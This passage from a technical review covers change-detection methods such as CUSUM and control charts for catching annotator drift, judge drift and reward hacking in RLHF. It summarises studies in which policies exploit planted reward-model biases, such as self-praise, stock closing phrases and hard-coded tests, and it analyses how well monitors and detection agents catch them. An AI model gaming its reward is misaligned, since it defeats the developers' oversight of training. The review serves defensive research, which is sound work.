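The delay of 350 items is consistent with Liu, Wang and colleagues' finding that even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 inspected samples per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. If 2% of items have known answers, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would see 20 of them a week, so 350 would take more than four months. Known-answer items are therefore more useful for detecting a change across the whole pool of annotators than for judging individuals.

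Repeated pairs require no trusted labels, but they can miss consistent errors, because annotators who misread new instructions the same way both times still agree with themselves. A small number of repeats is also weak evidence. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, one annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Among 80 hidden repeats, two of that annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few changes to establish drift.

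In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend known-answer items that have clear answers and the same format as ordinary ones. They select candidates by a reward model's confidence. For most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs with the highest confidence. In a test with 90 annotators, these items distinguished careful annotators from careless ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". But a tired annotator may still get the easy pairs right while guessing on close ones, and the chart would then understate the drift.

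Teams often judge each round of labelling separately. *MultiProSE* (2025), which presents an Arabic text dataset, added 100 known-answer texts to every round and discarded work that scored below 70%. An annotator whose true accuracy had fallen from 80% to 70% would still pass a round about 55% of the time. A CUSUM would carry the evidence from each round over to the next.

### Monitoring an AI labeler

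A team that knows when it will replace an AI labeler does not need a control chart to detect the change. Zhang and Yang propose auditing the new version with about 200 calls on known items before it scores anything important. They recommend withholding the new model if its scores have collapsed onto a few values, rescoring if the order of the items has changed, and recalibrating if all the scores have merely shifted.

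Unannounced changes require continuous monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested such monitoring on simulated streams of 1,200 items. At every fifth position, the current judge rescored one of 200 human-labelled items. A real version change moved average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected it in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items. With 50 human-labelled items, one at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only four runs.

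Li also compared methods on the same data. A rolling z-test at the 5% level raised false alarms in 75% of the streams with no change. A Page-Hinkley chart, a close relative of the CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 8% but detected the version change only 8% of the time, compared with 97% for Li's method. This is limited evidence against CUSUM-type charts because the streams had only about 180 known-item scores after the change, and Li calibrated the Page-Hinkley threshold on just 60 healthy streams.

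Too few known items can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In a test with a larger, artificial change in the judge and one known item in 20, the main quality monitor usually raised its alarm first, and Li's rule wrongly attributed the change to the system under evaluation in 48 of 60 runs. The two charts for preference labels have the same weakness, since the frozen-reference chart can raise an alarm 16,000 labels before the known-answer chart does. The lack of a second alarm during that time does not show that the prompts caused the first. Adding more known-answer items after the first alarm would identify the cause sooner.

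Regular human review can provide the trusted labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly review of about 300 outputs, with extra weight on new content. At that rate, a CUSUM would detect a fall in agreement from 80% to 70% in a little over a week, with about one false alarm every 67 weeks. The reviewers also found problems with the scoring criteria that may not have affected the agreement rate.

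### Gradual drift

The CUSUM is optimal for a sudden change of known size, but fatigue and slow turnover of annotators produce a gradual one. Suppose ε rises steadily from 20% to 30% over 10,000 labels. The CUSUM tuned to 30% does not drift upward until ε reaches about 25%, after 4,900 labels. Ignoring random fluctuations, it raises the alarm after about 8,400 labels, when ε is 28%. A chart tuned to 25% would raise it after about 7,400. Random fluctuations would usually trigger both alarms somewhat earlier.

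The final size of the drift is usually unknown too. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, 2022) addresses the same problem in monitoring medical procedures with a generalized likelihood ratio chart, but such a chart still models a gradual change as a single jump.

Astronomers have a similar problem with changing observers. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) notes that some observatories rotate observers who each work in their own way, which can make the counts oscillate. The study applies a two-sided CUSUM to standardised residuals and caps the sum at twice the alarm limit, because a large shift could otherwise keep the chart in alarm long after the shift ended. With the same cap, the label chart would fall back below its threshold about 1,250 labels after the noise returned to normal.

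### Monitoring the score vector

Agreement can stay constant while annotators' preferences change. If they start to favour longer answers, they may agree with the reference more often on some pairs and less often on others. A score vector can reveal such a change. It is the gradient of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, and it shows how the observation would pull on the fitted model. (Despite its name, it is unrelated to a reward model's scores.) Suppose a reward model computes its score from a vector of features h by a linear layer with weights w. For a preference pair, the score vector for that layer is

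(1 − σ(w·d))·d, where d = h_preferred − h_rejected.

At the best fit, these vectors average zero over the training data. If annotators begin to reward length, the average for new labels moves in the direction of the features that represent length. The chart can therefore show both that something changed and what it was.

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) monitors the average score vector with a multivariate EWMA chart. It sets the chart's limits by refitting the model to resampled training data and using the data left out of each resample to simulate future observations. In a simple regression example, the relationship changed at observation 201, and the chart raised an alarm at observation 258 in a typical run. Over repeated runs with no change, the false-alarm rate per observation stayed near the intended 0.001, while that of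 an earlier method with the same target exceeded 0.06.

The example required 100 refits, which would be impractical for a whole reward model but feasible for its final layer. A false alarm rate of 0.001 per observation is too high for long streams, since 100,000 healthy labels would produce about 100 readings above the limit, many of them in clusters. Wu and Apley did not calibrate the average run length because the simulations would have required too much computation.

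### Monitoring with few trusted labels or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict, from the input alone, where the first model is likely to make large errors. The method raises an alarm when the share of inputs that the second model flags as high-risk grows too much. On census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, with a false discovery proportion of 0.019. Its guarantee assumes that the share of low-error inputs wrongly flagged as high-risk does not increase. This assumption held in only about half of the tests, though the violations were usually small.

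This method can't detect label-noise drift by itself. If annotators make more errors on the same kinds of pairs, the inputs don't change, so the statistic doesn't either. But it can detect a shift toward prompts on which the frozen reference is unreliable, which can help explain an alarm from the agreement chart.

A few trusted labels make it possible to monitor the error rate directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a model's predictions as cheap labels and correct their bias with a small trusted sample. If we adapt this method to preference labels, the estimated error rate is the share of all labels that contradict the reference, plus a correction from a sample that experts relabel. The correction is the share of labels in that sample that contradict the experts minus the share that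 contradict the reference. A change in q then cancels out on average. With q = 0.85, ε = 20% and the best weight on the reference terms, this would reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by up to 38%.

Both methods test the average since monitoring began, so they are slow to detect late changes. If ε rises from 20% to 30% after 50,000 labels, the running average takes another 12,500 labels to reach 22%. A CUSUM on the corrected estimates would avoid most of this delay.

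## Detecting reward hacking

The proxy reward rises in healthy runs too, so a CUSUM that detects increases in it would raise an alarm in every successful run. The speed of the rise doesn't distinguish reward hacking from real improvement either, since the reward can suddenly accelerate when the policy learns a useful skill or when it finds a flaw in the reward model.

To detect reward hacking, a monitor needs a second signal besides the proxy reward. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies changes between training checkpoints by whether the proxy reward and a separate judge's score rise or fall. If both rise, the policy is improving. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's score falls, the policy is hacking the reward. If both fall, training is damaging the policy. If only the judge's score rises, the reward model is penalising something that the judge scores highly.

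### Waiting for the audit score to fall

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

d(α − β log d),

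where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

The peak is very flat. According to the formula, a policy has lost only 2% of its gain at 20% beyond the best distance, 11% at 50% beyond it, and 39% at twice the best distance. A fall in the audit score is therefore a late sign of overoptimization, and audit noise can easily hide the start of the fall.

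*EvalStop*, a proposal for platforms that run many training jobs on shared hardware, stops a job after k consecutive declines in an evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulated workloads, it stopped 99% of the hacking jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98% of the jobs it stopped were hacking. The simulator's designers decided how hacked and healthy scores behave, so these rates may not hold in real training.

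The false-alarm rate of such a rule depends heavily on k. If the true score is level and the readings are independent, any k + 1 readings are in falling order with probability 1/(k + 1)!. The first false alarm comes after about 8 readings on average for k = 2, 30 for k = 3 and 840 for k = 5. The rule also ignores the size of each decline, and a single chance increase resets the count. If the true score falls by a tenth of a standard deviation per evaluation, the chance that a reading is lower than the one before it rises only from 50% to 53%, whereas a CUSUM would accumulate those small declines.

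### The gap between proxy reward and audit score

Comparing the reward model's score with the audit score on the same outputs is better than tracking the audit score alone. Outputs differ greatly in quality, but much of that variation affects both scores and cancels in the difference. The gap also widens if the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality stops improving, even before the audit score falls.

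Suppose both scores use a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy finds a phrase that adds 0.5 to the proxy reward. When 10% of outputs contain the phrase, the average gap has grown by 0.05. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that their automated judge differed from human ratings by 0.095 on average, which gives a rough noise standard deviation of 0.12 if the differences are normal. Each audited output then provides about 0.087 nats of evidence. With one false alarm per million audited outputs, the delay log γ / I is about 160 audited outputs, or ten steps at 16 audits per step.

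If the hack also lowers true quality by 0.05, a chart of the audit score alone could detect it, but would need about 1,000 audited outputs, or 62 steps, if the standard deviation of quality across outputs is 0.3.

A trained reward model's scores have no fixed zero or unit, so a developer can't just subtract the audit score from the proxy reward. One solution is to use a control run to fit a function that predicts the audit score from the proxy reward, then chart the difference between the actual and predicted audit scores. Retraining the reward model changes its scale, so the developer has to fit the function again.

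The audit also has to be free of the bias that the policy exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one policy with a judge that rewarded self-praise. That policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the hacked policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so an audit based on Arena-Hard would have missed the hack. The researchers suspect that the evaluator gave higher scores to the same patterns that the policy had learned to exploit.

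Two reasonable judges can disagree about whether scores rose or fell. Abahana scored outputs with one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, using the same instructions. The judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. On individual prompts, this happened in only 75 of 1,920 cases, which suggests that many of the average changes were too small to mean much.

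In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) track the correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings instead of the gap between them. When a policy was trained against a GPT-4 judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. Their alarm goes off when the drop exceeds the average drop during calibration by two standard deviations, which happened at the fourth checkpoint. Across their experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters began preferring the policy's answers less than half the time.

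That is a useful lead, but if the readings were independent and normally distributed, about one healthy run in five would cross the limit within ten checkpoints. Tracking this correlation also requires new human ratings at every checkpoint. With 100 ratings, a correlation of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.03, small enough for a drop of 0.15 to stand out.

### Counting shortcuts

If a developer suspects a particular shortcut, such as a stock closing phrase, a script can count how many outputs use it, with little enough compute to check every output. A rise from 2% to 10% provides 0.084 nats of evidence per output, or 5.4 nats per batch of 64, so a CUSUM would usually detect the change within three batches at one false alarm per million outputs. Knowing what to count is difficult. Some shortcuts are also legitimate in moderation. For example, a policy may use more lists because they help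 readers.

Akter and colleagues' stress test looks for a broader class of shortcuts. It rewrites each output in five ways that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and in five ways that change the wording but keep the format. If Δ_fmt and Δ_cnt are the average losses in judge score from the two kinds of rewriting, the test statistic is

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

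where ε is a small constant. A high value means that the score depends mainly on format. In one legitimate answer, the losses were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, which gives G ≈ 0.35. In a hacked answer they were 0.31 and −0.12, because paraphrasing improved the score. G is then about 1.6, although Akter and colleagues describe it as lying between 0 and 1. A monitor would need a rule for such cases, and also for outputs where the two losses nearly cancel.

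Across four tasks and two judges, human annotators judged 70% to 74% of the outputs flagged by the detector to be hacked, and the detector found 74% to 79% of the hacked outputs. It also flagged a reported 6.2% of legitimate outputs. At that rate a single flag is weak evidence of hacking, but a chart of the share of flagged outputs could detect an increase. If 10% of outputs start to exploit the judge, the share rises from 6.2% to about 13.4%. This provides 0.035 nats of evidence per output, so detection takes about 400 outputs at one false alarm per million. With ten rewrites per output, that requires about 4,000 extra judge calls.

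### Answer length and distance from the start

Answer length is easy to measure, and reward models often favour long answers. Miao and colleagues designed a reward model to ignore irrelevant features, and found that policies trained against it wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

Output length alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. Akter and colleagues compared detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A detector that used only length scored 0.534, compared with 0.734 for their full method. In Abahana's data, the correlation between an answer's length and whether the policy was hacking was only 0.083. When length changes suddenly, it makes sense to read some outputs before deciding whether to stop the run.

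The distance from the starting policy has a similar problem, because a policy can't improve without moving away from it. Gao and colleagues' curve peaks at a particular distance, but finding that distance requires estimating α and β from audit scores. Abahana's two prediction models gave different results for distance. It ranked second among the warning signs in a random forest, but was a minor factor in a logistic regression, where a larger distance slightly lowered the predicted risk of hacking.

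Distance may be more useful for aligning runs. A run with a higher learning rate reaches the same distance in fewer steps, so it is fairer to compare its audit score with a control run's at the same distance than at the same step.

### Outliers inside the reward model

Miao and colleagues look for signs of hacking in the reward model's internal representation of each output. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses every output into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favors keeping information that predicts human preferences in this vector and discarding the rest.

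The monitor first collects outputs from the starting policy and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. For each new output, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The covariance matrix gives more weight to movement in directions in which the starting outputs hardly vary. If the starting vectors follow a K-dimensional normal distribution, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. An output's p-value is the probability that a starting output would have at least as large a distance. For K = 128, the average squared distance is 128, and an output has a p-value below 0.01 if its squared distance exceeds about 168. The share of outputs with p-values below 0.01 is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

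In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, the outputs that GPT-4 identified as hacked were far from the starting cluster, while normal outputs stayed close to it. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. GPT-4 checked for only three kinds of hacking (repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question), so the tests provide little evidence about fluent but false answers.

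Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training a policy against an ordinary reward model. They compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. On two datasets, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy more often when training was stopped early than when it ran in full or used a KL penalty. They don't report a stopping threshold or a false-alarm rate. The method works only with InfoRM's representation, because outliers in the ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking, so a team with an ordinary reward model would have to train an InfoRM model as a monitor. They also use the distance behind MOP as a training penalty, but the distance becomes less useful as a warning if the policy learns to keep it small.

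### MOP as a control chart

MOP is a proportion, so a CUSUM can monitor it in the same way as label agreement. If the share of outliers rises from 1% to 5%, the information rate is

0.05 × log(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041 nats per output.

A batch of 256 outputs provides 10.6 nats of evidence. For an average run length of 10,000 batches, the threshold is log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, so one or two batches are enough to raise an alarm. Miao and colleagues used batches of 64, which provide 2.6 nats each, so their monitor would need about four.

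This estimate is optimistic because a healthy policy also moves away from its starting point. If ordinary progress increased the share of outliers to 2%, the same chart would raise a false alarm about every 100 batches instead of every 10,000 or more. Above 2.5%, the sum drifts upward and will eventually trigger a false alarm. Even at the start, the share may exceed 1%, because Miao and colleagues remove extreme outputs before fitting the normal distribution, which makes the fitted spread too narrow.

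Control runs can correct for this if they show how many outliers a healthy policy produces at each stage of training. If 3% of a healthy policy's outputs are outliers late in training and hacking raises that to 7%, each output still provides 0.020 nats of evidence, and detection takes about seven batches of 64. A higher baseline therefore does little harm by itself, but basing the alarm limit on the wrong baseline is dangerous.

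Counting outliers also discards information about smaller shifts. If every output shifted by two standard deviations in one of 128 independent directions, the share of outliers would rise only from 1% to about 2%, although the average vector would have clearly moved. A multivariate chart of the average vector would detect the shift much sooner, but it would also be more sensitive to healthy progress.

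### Planting a known bias

CHERRL, the test environment in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases to date the onset of hacking, uses two language model judges. The first gives each answer a clean score between 0 and 1. The second checks for a chosen feature and returns b = 1 if it is present and b = 0 otherwise. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5b.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an instruction-following dataset, VerInstruct, and a medical one, HealthBench. They did four runs on each dataset and planted a different bias in each run: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format. Six of the eight runs led to hacking.

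The onset of reward hacking is dated to the first step at which the average gap between proxy reward and clean score is at least some threshold and the shortcut also appears in at least a set share of high-scoring outputs. Both conditions are tested at several levels, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, so there are 12 combinations. The most common of the 12 resulting dates is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest dates form an interval around it.

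| Run | Reference onset (step) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closings | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The reference onset comes after the policy first uses the shortcut. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs already receive it. Shortcuts are also overrepresented among high-scoring outputs, because an output with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, compared with 0.99 without it. The rule smooths both measurements over five steps, two of them in the future, so a live version would be at least two steps late.

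Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the shortcut was more common among good answers in the first 60 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training initially reinforces such shortcuts along with the good answers. This pattern makes monitoring harder, because the earliest hacks leave the least data from before the hacking to use as a baseline and look the most like good answers.

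Some hacks also spread quickly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the shortcut appeared in 20% of outputs at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. A 20-step detection delay would cover most of that rise. The same delay would matter much less for the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30%.

### How well the CHERRL detectors did

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent, RHDA, that reads a training log containing prompts, outputs, proxy rewards and scoring rubrics, but no clean scores. It looks for differences between early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut, measures how common it is, and narrows down when it emerged. They compared two versions of RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested two simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps,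 with three examples from each.

The detectors are ranked by total distance from the reference onsets, which treats early and late errors alike. Change detection distinguishes the two, so the table shows them separately. Each number is the error in steps for one run.

| Detector | Too early | Delay after onset | Missed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 5, 6 | 4, 7, 16, 82 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 1, 15 | 11, 15, 41, 84 | 0 |
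| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | none | 5, 12, 14, 23, 40, 104 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 14, 15 | 0, 2, 102, 136 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 8, 10, 180 | 19, 22, 35 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 302 | 9, 12, 30, 33, 34 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 18, 146 | 53 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor with proxy reward | 38, 188 | 74 | 3 |

Dates a few steps early are harmless because the shortcut was already spreading, but a date 180 or 302 steps early is in practice a false alarm. Claude Code with Haiku has the largest total error among the agents, but 302 of its 420 steps come from one false alarm, and its average delay in the other five runs is 24 steps. Both versions of RHDA have their largest delays in the rigid-format run, where their dates are 82 and 84 steps late but still within the reference interval.

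Both reasoning monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and access to the proxy reward did not help. A polite closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer, and only comparing answers over time shows that the policy has begun to use it everywhere.

However, none of these numbers measures live detection delay, because the agents had the whole log, including the end of training, where the shortcut was obvious. An agent that dated the onset to step 482 may have relied on outputs from much later steps. Measuring live delay would require giving the agent only the log up to the current step and recording when it first raised an alarm.

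Wang, Hao and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in healthy runs either. Two of their eight training runs never led to hacking, but they didn't test the detectors on those runs. Doing so would have told them little anyway, because a team needs 59 healthy runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector raises false alarms in fewer than 5% of healthy runs.

Agents and control charts could work well together. An agent is good at proposing which shortcut to count, and a chart can then track how often it appears at each step, with a known false-alarm rate. If a shortcut that normally appears in 2% of outputs reaches 20%, a batch of 64 outputs provides 19 nats of evidence, enough to trigger an alarm from that batch alone.

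### How much onset times vary

The CHERRL study dates a single onset of hacking for each setting in its main experiments. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how repeated runs differ, using 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the policy could write its own weak tests, and in the other it could hard-code answers to visible examples. The reward came from running code, so these experiments show how hacking spreads through a policy but not how a trained reward model fails.

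They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. For each prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other output. It learns from reference runs how a reward for one outcome changes the probabilities on every prompt, then generates many possible training runs for a new configuration.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would start in eight new configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error for the median onset was 11.3%. When they used the median of five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same configuration, the error was 23.5%. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, this error implies a standard deviation of about 40% of the typical onset. The onset in a single run is therefore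 a poor predictor of the onset in the next.

A higher initial rate of hacking did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt. The prompt orders that Deng and colleagues chose with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

The simulated onset times could also supply the prior that Bayesian detection requires. Suppose 90 of 100 simulated runs have not reached onset by step 200, and nine of them reach it in the next 20 steps. The probability of onset is then about 0.5% per step in that period. A monitor should raise an alarm long before half of the outputs are hacks, so the prior should define onset by a lower share, such as 5%. When a run never reaches half, Deng and colleagues record its final step as the onset, but a prior should treat that run as having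 no onset.

### Warning signs before hacking begins

Signs that precede the hack would allow an even earlier alarm. Abahana tested this with small policies about the size of GPT-2, using 1,920 pairs of answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. A logistic regression predicted hacking using only measurements from before each change, including the proxy reward, judge scores, answer length and distance from the starting policy. Its AUC was 0.821, meaning it ranked a random hacking case above a random non-hacking case 82% of the time.

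When events are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUC is good. About 38 of the 576 test cases were hacks. The model caught 30 of them but also flagged about 150 others, so only one warning in six was correct. Abahana recommends using the model to choose which outputs to review. The random split put the same prompts and training runs in both the training and test data, so performance on a new run could be worse.

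Another problem with the labels is that many of the labelled hacks may be noise. Abahana counts a case as hacking if the proxy reward rises and the main judge's score falls, however small the changes. Both scores changed in 448 of the 1,920 cases, and 127 of those met the definition. About 112 would have met it if the directions had been random.

Noise could also explain much of the predictive success. A high previous judge score was the strongest warning sign, and a low previous proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. An unusually high score tends to fall at the next measurement and an unusually low one tends to rise, even if the policy has not changed.

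In three of Abahana's 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no hacking although individual prompts did. Monitoring only the average can therefore miss a hack that works on only a few prompts. Auditing the same prompts at every checkpoint would make such a hack easier to find, if the judge is consistent enough.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to detect a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still rare. The researchers began the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then let the model continue. They multiplied the rate of successful exploits by the probability that the model would write that opening itself, divided by the probability that the method used to generate the opening would produce it. This technique, importance sampling, can in principle estimate the rate of events too rare to observe directly.

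The early estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000, but the slope of their trend over the first few checkpoints predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a 10% success rate. The AUC of this prediction was 0.90 after five or six training steps and 1.00 after about a dozen.

EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive. The 16 test cases came from only a few models, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The estimates are too erratic for an ordinary control chart. Between two early checkpoints, the estimated exploit rate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything, so a method that starts with deliberate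 cheating can miss how hacking first appears.

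## Why training data are not independent and identically distributed

The thresholds so far assume that healthy observations are independent draws from one distribution. Training violates both parts of this assumption. Each loss depends on weights produced by the previous steps, so neighbouring losses are related, and training is meant to change the distribution of losses. Xie and colleagues list temporal dependence and non-stationary data among the main challenges to the classical methods.

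Part of the theory still holds when data are dependent. A CUSUM with a threshold of b nats has an average run length of at least e^b as long as each likelihood ratio averages 1 in healthy data, given all earlier observations. Ratios of the correct conditional distributions meet this condition however dependent the data are. Moustakides's exact optimality result no longer holds, but a weaker form of optimality can. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1981 proof by Lai for the related problem of deciding between two hypotheses. It shows that Wald's classical test stays asymptotically optimal for dependent data if the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough to a constant. Lai later developed a theory of change detection for dependent data.

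Developers rarely know the conditional distributions and use a chart built for i.i.d. data anyway. How much this harms detection depends heavily on whether independence or identical distribution fails.

### Trend

Suppose a reward model's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.48 over its first 1,000 steps. If each step uses eight pairs, and the loss per pair has the standard deviation of 0.6 assumed earlier, one step's loss has a standard deviation of 0.21. The loss therefore falls by an average of 0.001 standard deviations per step, which is far too little to see from one step to the next.

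A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 9.1 watches for a rise, with the starting loss as its fixed baseline. At step 300 a failure raises the loss by one standard deviation. The earlier decline has already used up 0.3 of that, so x_t averages 0.7 and keeps falling by 0.001 per step. Ignoring noise, the recursion gives

0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.699 − 0.5 = 0.399, then 0.399 + 0.698 − 0.5 = 0.597,

and the sum reaches 9.1 at the 53rd step. The later the failure, the worse the delay.

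| Failure begins at step | First addition to the sum | Steps to reach 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 24 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 32 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 53 |
| 400 | 0.1 | never (the sum peaks at about 5) |

From step 500 on, the failure does not make the sum drift upward, because the chart tests whether the loss is higher than at the start. By step 1,000, a failing run's loss is only as high as an untrained model's.

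A chart for rising reward has the opposite problem, because it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If the reward climbs by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the average addition to the sum is 0.001t − 0.5, which is positive after step 500. The sum then reaches the alarm threshold of 9.1 at about step 635, and noise usually triggers the alarm earlier.

Using a control run's curve as the baseline removes most of the trend. But a healthy run that learns slightly more slowly, and so lags 100 steps behind the control run, sits 0.1 standard deviations above the baseline. This error cut γ from 60,000 to about 12,000 in the earlier calculation.

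### Changing variance and planned changes

At the start of a training run, every pair has a loss close to ln 2, so the losses hardly vary. While score differences are small, the standard deviation of the loss is about half that of the score differences, so it grows as the model learns to separate good answers from bad ones and the mean loss falls.

An estimate of σ from the first steps is therefore too small for later steps. By Siegmund's formula, the same CUSUM has a γ of about 4,200 instead of 60,000 if the true standard deviation is 20% above the estimate, and about 110 if it is twice the estimate.

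Gradient norms change too. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the norm exceeded the clipping threshold of 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second. An alarm set at that threshold would have gone off about three times as often in the first phase as in the second.

Some changes are deliberate. The same model's average loss jumped from 0.88 at the end of phase 1 to 1.10 at the start of phase 2, when the team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again. That is roughly 18 units on the scale of the K2 Team's spike score. A chart would be correct to signal, since the distribution did change, but the team would not need the alarm because it had scheduled the change.

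Planned drops in loss are more dangerous because they hide failures. Between the first and second stages of mid-training, the loss fell from 0.65 to 0.51. A failure that then raised it by 0.1, to 0.61, would still have looked like an improvement over the old baseline. Reward model developers run the same risk whenever they add an easier source of preference pairs partway through training.

### Correlation between steps

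The standard model for correlated data is the first-order autoregression, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Values j steps apart then have correlation φ^j. A CUSUM adds values up, so what matters to it is the variance of long sums. Per observation, this long-run variance is

σ²(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + …) = σ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

which is 3σ² at φ = 0.5. Healthy values now come in streaks, and a streak of high ones looks to the chart like a small lasting shift.

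Dividing everything by √3 makes the long-run variance 1 again and lets us calculate the effect on false alarms. The design k = 0.5, h = 5 becomes k = 0.289, h = 2.89, and Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of 42 instead of 938. The fall is steep because the run length grows roughly exponentially in kh divided by the long-run variance, so tripling the variance cuts the exponent to a third.

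According to Chin and Apley (2008) in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, Johnson and Bagshaw treated the sums in 1974 as a continuous random path and derived a run length of about h² divided by the long-run variance. That formula applies to a sum with no drift, for which a correlation of 0.5 cuts the run length only to a third. The allowance k makes false alarms very rare in independent data, but it also makes the chart very sensitive to correlation. Johnson and Bagshaw concluded that the CUSUM is not robust to departures from independence, according to *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*.

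Simulations support the direction of the figure of 42 but not its exact size. In *New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles*, Lee (2011) set two-sided CUSUM and Shewhart charts for an average run length of 10,000 and ran them on data with φ = 0.7. The columns below for correlated data are Lee's results, and those for independent data come from Siegmund's formula and the normal distribution.

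| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, independent | CUSUM, φ = 0.7 | Shewhart, independent | Shewhart, φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 10,000 | 74 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 40 | 2,900 | 3,300 |
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 520 | 660 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 34 | 58 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

The scaled formula predicts a run length of 22 for Lee's CUSUM, less than a third of the simulated 74. One reason is that the overshoot correction of 1.166 assumes independent steps. If the formula underestimates the run length at φ = 0.5 by at most the same factor, about 3.4, the true value there is between about 40 and 140. Anywhere in that range, a chart designed for one false alarm in 938 steps would produce dozens in a 3,000-step run.

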